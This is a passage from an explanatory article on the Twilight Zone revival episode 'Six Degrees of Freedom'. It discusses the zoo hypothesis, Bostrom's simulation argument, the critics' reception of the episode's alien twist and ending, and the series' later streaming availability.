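The astronomer John Ball described a similar arrangement in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973). He proposed that intelligent life may be almost everywhere, and that it leaves us alone because it has set us aside "as part of a wilderness area or zoo". He also suggested a "laboratory" version, in which aliens experiment on us, which would fit a faked voyage better.

*A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) describes a variant in which aliens make contact once we reach some technological, intellectual or social milestone, which is almost exactly what the watchers do. The paper also discusses the possibility that aliens are waiting for us to speak first, and describes a website inviting any who are already observing us to get in touch, for instance by email. Pierson similarly shouts at his hidden audience, though he thought he was addressing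 his employers.

It is hard to check whether such watchers exist. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) separates aliens who have merely gone unnoticed, perhaps in the asteroid belt, from aliens who deliberately conceal themselves. We can look for the first kind, but the paper calls deliberate concealment untestable. The episode's watchers hide deliberately, though imperfectly if one of them did appear on Pierson's screen.

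A zoo also needs every visitor to obey the rules. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (Forgan, 2011) argues that this would require one early, long-lived civilisation to control the whole galaxy, and that such control is unlikely. Hanson finds it natural for aliens to keep a few nature reserves, but not to make nearly everything we can see into one. A single rebel with the power of one star could send a signal we could detect from across the universe.

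*Oumuamua Is Not a Probe Sent to our Solar System* (2021) objects that the hypothesis gives humans too central a role. Nearby aliens with space telescopes would have noticed that Earth was interesting long before there were humans to hide from, and their machines would be easy to see by now. This is a fair objection to aliens who arrived to study life in general, but it is weaker against aliens who planned from the start to wait for intelligence.

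Others take the zoo hypothesis more seriously. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2023), in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations down to the zoo…*, conclude that technological civilisations are either extremely rare in our galaxy or hiding from us, and that continued exploration might settle the question within fifty years. The episode avoids the problem of rebels by showing only one group of aliens.

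### Bostrom's simulation argument

The possibility that the aliens' words couldn't touch, a fully computed world, has a serious argument behind it. Bostrom published it in 2003 as *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* He assumes that a suitably programmed computer could be conscious, and that a technologically mature civilisation could run vast numbers of "ancestor simulations", detailed re-creations of the people who came before it. He then argues that at least one of the following is true:

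- Almost no civilisation at our stage reaches technological maturity.
- Almost no mature civilisation runs ancestor simulations.
- Almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

The argument is a matter of counting. Let p be the fraction of civilisations that reach maturity, q the fraction of those that run ancestor simulations, and N the average number that each of these runs. If a simulation contains about as many people as a real history, the fraction of people who are simulated is

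f = pqN / (pqN + 1)

Suppose one civilisation in 1,000 reaches technological maturity, one in 100 of those runs simulations, and each of these runs a million. That averages ten simulations for every civilisation. If each simulation has as many people as a real civilisation, 10/11 of all people, or about 91%, are simulated. Since simulated people would have the same sort of experiences as everyone else, Bostrom says we should put our own chance of being simulated at about the same figure. That chance is small only if very few civilisations mature or those that do run very few simulations.

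The philosopher Jonathan Birch objected in 2013 that Bostrom's argument depends on selective scepticism. Bostrom relies on what we have learned about physics and computers, but if we are simulated, we may know nothing about the computers in the world outside. One reply takes the two cases separately. If we aren't simulated, our evidence about computers is sound and the argument holds. If we are, the argument's most startling possibility is already true. The reply works, but it doesn't provide trustworthy values for p, q and N.

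None of this helps Pierson. He could expose a film set by opening the airlock, but in a simulated world he would see only what the program produced next. Dropping a pen wouldn't settle the question either, because a good simulation of a spinning ship would make it land in the right place. Pierson could wake up outside the simulation if he had a real body there, like the hero of *The Matrix*, but the people in Bostrom's simulations have no other bodies. Bostrom's argument also doesn't fit the watchers, because it concerns civilisations that simulate their own ancestors, and the watchers aren't our descendants.

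The simulation argument includes the possibility that nearly every civilisation dies out before technological maturity, which is close to Hanson's idea of a Great Filter that still lies ahead of us. They aren't quite the same, because a civilisation could mature, stay at home and run simulations without ever becoming visible from afar.

The crew could well be simulated even if most life fails, as the watchers say. In the example above, 999 civilisations in 1,000 fail and 91% of people are simulated. With the other numbers unchanged, all but one civilisation in a million would have to fail before that figure dropped to about 1%.

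## What did critics think, and were they right about the ending?

Reviewers in 2019 tended to enjoy the voyage more than the aliens. Noel Murray's A.V. Club review, *The Twilight Zone heads to Mars, with the fate of humanity on the line* (2019), gave the episode a B+. Den of Geek gave it 3.5 out of 5, Vulture three stars, The Workprint a C+, and Joy, in Sci-Fi Bulletin, 7 out of 10. Bureau 42, which scores seven qualities out of six points each, gave it 34 out of 42, with full marks for effects and only two points for originality. Goomba Stomp's *“Six Degrees of Freedom” Fails to Achieve Any Liftoff* gives no grade but calls the episode possibly the most disappointing of the season. These seven reviews are too few to show what critics in general thought.

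The reviewers' grades don't reliably show what they thought of the ending. Den of Geek calls it "a whimper of an ending" but still counts the episode among the revival's best. Vulture's reviewer gives a slightly lower score, three stars, but defends the ending and mainly dislikes the length. Some of the goodwill came from relief that the episode was less preachy than the revival's reputation suggested. Lightspeed's *Media Reviews* (2019) singles it out as less political than the rest of the season and praises it as a bottle show, an episode that stays on a single set with a small cast.

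Five later rankings place the episode either fifth or ninth among the ten in the first season. Paste's *Jordan Peele’s The Twilight Zone Season 1 Episodes, Ranked* and Cinema Crazed's *The Five Best Episodes of 2019’s “The Twilight Zone” Season 1* both put it fifth, and Rowles (2019), in *Ranking the Episodes in the First Season of 'The Twilight Zone'*, put it ninth. Of the two lists that rank all 20 episodes of the revival, TVLine's *All 20 Episodes Of Jordan Peele's Twilight Zone Reboot, Ranked* has it ninth, and Dread Central's *The Ultimate Ranking Of Jordan Peele’s ‘The Twilight Zone’* has it sixteenth. Counting only first-season episodes, it is fifth and ninth on those lists. ComicBook.com's *The 10 Best Jordan Peele Twilight Zone Episodes, Ranked* leaves it out.

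Rowles and Dread Central both ranked the episode low, but neither blamed the aliens. Rowles saw "a kernel of a decent idea" but disliked nearly the whole season, while Dread Central loved the series and only found this episode a little slow. Cinema Crazed praised the "great surprise ending", and TVLine thought the twist would suit the original series. Staniforth (2026), in *The Twilight Zone Reboot From An Oscar-Winning Horror Writer*, thinks the revival as a whole deserves a second look.

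### What viewers expected to see outside the window

Many reviews compare the episode with the first season of the original series, and three of the older stories help explain why viewers expected a different ending.

The trainee astronaut in "Where Is Everybody?" only imagines his empty town, because the Air Force has shut him in an isolation booth to test whether he could stand a trip to the Moon. In "Third from the Sun", a scientist and a pilot steal an experimental spaceship to get their families away from a nuclear war. The ending reveals that they are fleeing to Earth from another planet. The escape reminded Den of Geek of "Third from the Sun", although Brandt's crew leave their families behind.

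The closest match is "I Shot an Arrow Into the Air", in which astronauts crash on what they think is an asteroid, with very little water. One of them kills for the water, then climbs a ridge, sees telephone poles and a road sign, and realizes they crashed in the Nevada desert, a short walk from help.

TV Obsessive describes the script as "openly baiting" viewers who remember that story. In the first few minutes, the shield closes over the only large window, so they expect it to open on a green and peaceful Earth. Pierson's theory then strengthens that expectation, because it offers the same solution in more detail.

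When the shield opens on Mars, it surprises anyone who guessed that the ship was still on Earth. The twist works well because that guess was also the hopeful one. If there had been a hangar or a Nevada desert outside, everyone's family would still be alive. The episode has therefore already delivered one grim twist before the aliens speak.

### Do the aliens come out of nowhere?

TV Obsessive's reviewer admired the first 50 minutes as hard science fiction but called the idea of the aliens "a bit, well, dumb". He objected to "springing it on us without prior precedent" rather than to aliens as such.

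The episode gives some hints of its ending. In orbit, Pierson tells the crew why nobody has found life elsewhere and describes the test that the aliens later apply. Months later, he sees a figure on one of TINA's screens. His dinner-table example of a false alarm is also a play about Martians. What to Watch found the foreshadowing in much of the episode almost too obvious, though its reviewer mostly meant the covered window.

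The figure that Pierson sees on the screen is probably a real clue, though fans who finished the season might suspect it is only a joke. The producers hid a man in a suit in every episode, and the finale reveals a blurred version of him to be Rod Serling. But Bell found this episode's hidden man in Brandt's graduation photograph (*We Found Blurryman in Every Episode of Jordan Peele's The Twilight Zone*).

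Both of the main clues are easy to misread. Human testers could have appeared on the screen as easily as aliens, and the Great Filter speech seems to be there only to get the crew to Mars. This ambiguity seems fair, since a clue that pointed only to aliens would have given away the ending.

The clues don't prepare viewers for the change in tone. The episode spends nearly an hour on grief, rationing and the toilet, then cuts to a slimy man listening to subtitled aliens. TV Obsessive's reviewer also complains about this, and here he has a point. The script hints at aliens, but the crew's ordinary life never becomes strange enough for the last scene to feel like part of the same story.

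### Did the characters give the twist away?

Den of Geek and The Workprint have nearly the opposite complaint. Den of Geek says the characters "essentially 'figure it out'" if you combine a few of their theories. The Workprint calls the twist "an amalgam of every character's ideas" and says the constant theorising felt like reading fans' guesses on social media.

The critics are right that Pierson suggests both the test and the watchers, but he only partly anticipates the twist, because nobody aboard suggests that the watchers are aliens.

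A half-right guess didn't hurt "The Monsters Are Due on Maple Street", one of the most admired episodes of the original series. The power fails on a suburban street after something flashes overhead, and a boy who reads comics says that aliens have sent a family ahead, disguised as humans. The neighbours accuse one another, one of them shoots a man, and the street ends in a riot. Two aliens watching from a hill have been switching the power on and off, and they remark that humans will do the rest themselves. The boy was right that aliens were involved but wrong about the family, and the story is frightening because the neighbours act on his mistake.

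Den of Geek makes a better point with another old episode, "Shadow Play", in which a condemned man insists that everyone around him exists only in his recurring nightmare. Viewers hear this explanation early, and the ending makes it worse because he is executed and the dream starts again. Den of Geek says an ending like this should confirm a nightmare or add another layer to the mystery.

"Six Degrees of Freedom" could have ended on such a nightmare. Pierson learns that he was right about being watched, but this doesn't bring anyone back, and the aliens saw the war and let it happen. A few more seconds on his face as he realized this might have been devastating, but the episode hurries on to salvation. It also brings Pierson back alive, which undoes the only death aboard, and Den of Geek reasonably complains that this weakens the stakes.

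### Is it too long?

The most common complaint, even among reviewers who liked the episode, is that it is too long. Murray calls the running time "unnecessarily long", and Joy sees "a great 30-minute episode" within the hour. Bureau 42's examples of padding include old NASA footage and a repeated song.

By Prime Video's running times, the episode is nine minutes longer than the average for the revival's first season, and only "The Comedian" is longer. Paste points out that the original series had already tried longer episodes in its fourth season, when it doubled them from about 25 minutes and padded many of them.

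Yet Paste also credits "Six Degrees of Freedom" with some of the tightest pacing of the season, and Murray found it easy to watch. Den of Geek and Bureau 42 even wanted more of some things, such as the crew's grief, which gets little time. Den of Geek adds that the jumps forward in time make the trip feel shorter than it is, and so less believable as an ordeal. The problem seems to be how the episode uses its hour. Cutting the archive footage and some of the theorising would have left room for the people the crew have lost, who are mostly a voice on an answering machine or a passing mention.

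The length also makes the ending harder to get right. A twist can carry a 25-minute story almost by itself. After 50 minutes with the same five people, viewers care what happens to them, but the last scene leaves four of them standing on Mars and introduces somebody new. Connolly, in *The Twilight Zone Streaming Guide*, recommends the episode but thinks the ending could have had more impact. She was writing for TV Guide, which CBS owned, but she still told readers to skip four of the season's ten episodes.

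### Would anyone send these people to Mars?

Goomba Stomp's reviewer did not find the crew believable at all. Before launch they sing so loudly that they nearly miss an urgent message, and he thinks they behave worse from there, calling them "horny, petty, oblivious, or power-mad". He says the original series usually put one unstable person aboard a ship of sensible ones so that viewers could see how a single bad idea spreads, but here all five are unstable, so there is no contrast.

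The complaint about the song is fair, since no real commander would cut off ground control to play it minutes before a launch. His objection to the crew's later outbursts is weaker. Bureau 42 also found them psychologically odd for astronauts, but made allowances because they may be the last people alive. No selection board could test how someone would react to that. During the flare, four of the five do what they have trained to do, and they later land the ship without help from Earth.

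The script also includes the contrast he misses, but reverses it. The unstable character is also the most methodical person aboard, and he endangers everyone by trusting his own calculations too much.

Goomba Stomp's other objection, to the aliens' reason for saving humanity, is harder to answer. The reviewer writes that they decide humans are worth saving because they are "capable of…what, exactly?" He says the crew chose to die on the way to Mars instead of in orbit, and he can't see why that should impress anyone. He is right that reaching Mars is a poor test of whether a species is worth saving.

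### The case for the ending

Vulture makes the best case for the ending, arguing that the crew's achievement is how they treat each other. They never all turn on one another, even under the worst pressure. One of them tells another, "I'll help you if you help me." For Vulture, the aliens' approval therefore "feels right as the culmination" of the episode.

Vulture, The Workprint and Joy all point out that this makes the ending a reversal of "Maple Street". In both stories aliens watch a small group under pressure and judge the species. The astronauts hold a birthday party after losing everyone they know, while the neighbours on Maple Street are killing each other by nightfall after losing only their electricity.

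Vulture's reading is attractive, and the crew's behaviour supports it, but the aliens don't give it as their reason. They never mention kindness or cooperation, and they single out Pierson, who cooperated least, for praise.

Serling's aliens also work better because they explain the flickering lights and the car that starts by itself, which have puzzled viewers throughout. The aliens in "Six Degrees of Freedom" explain only a face on a screen and perhaps a floating pen. The crew would have argued, grieved and landed the same way without them, so the ending feels tacked on even though the script sets it up.

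The twist wasn't new either. Bureau 42 marked the episode down because a recent one had used the same twist with different intentions. It probably meant "A Traveler", shown two weeks earlier, in which an alien turns the residents of a small Alaskan town against each other. Paste and Cinema Crazed compare that episode to "Maple Street" too.

Paste would have dropped the twist altogether, and that probably would have made a better episode. It would have lost the reversal of "Maple Street", but the episode can show the crew's decency without aliens observing it. The story would have been bleaker if it had ended on the red mountains, with Pierson dead because of a mistake and nobody coming to help the other four.

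### What became of the series

CBS All Access renewed the revival on 29 April 2019, three days before releasing this episode, and released all ten episodes of the second season on 25 June 2020. There was no third season. In February 2021, Sci-Fi Bulletin's *No more journeys to The Twilight Zone* reported that the show was missing from the plans for Paramount+, the service that replaced CBS All Access. Many later articles call the show's end a cancellation, but the producers said they chose to stop because they had told the stories they wanted to tell.

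Paramount+ removed the series and eight other originals around the start of February 2023, according to TVLine's *Paramount+ Removes 9 Shows Ahead Of Showtime Merger* (2023). The series later became available free with advertisements on Amazon's Freevee, and Prime Video still listed the colour episodes as free in September 2025. The rights to the black-and-white versions had lapsed by then.

In June 2026, unSUB, a guide to streaming services, listed no way to stream it in the United States, and Rotten Tomatoes offered only a link to buy it from Fandango at Home. Copson's *How & Where to Watch The Twilight Zone Online* still directs Americans to Amazon, but its availability check, dated 2 August 2026, lists only Colombia, Ecuador and Australia, on Prime Video and the Australian service Stan. American viewers can also look for the DVDs, since both seasons came out on disc, according to Bloody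 Disgusting's *Paramount+ Has Removed the “Twilight Zone” Reboot from Its Streaming Service*.
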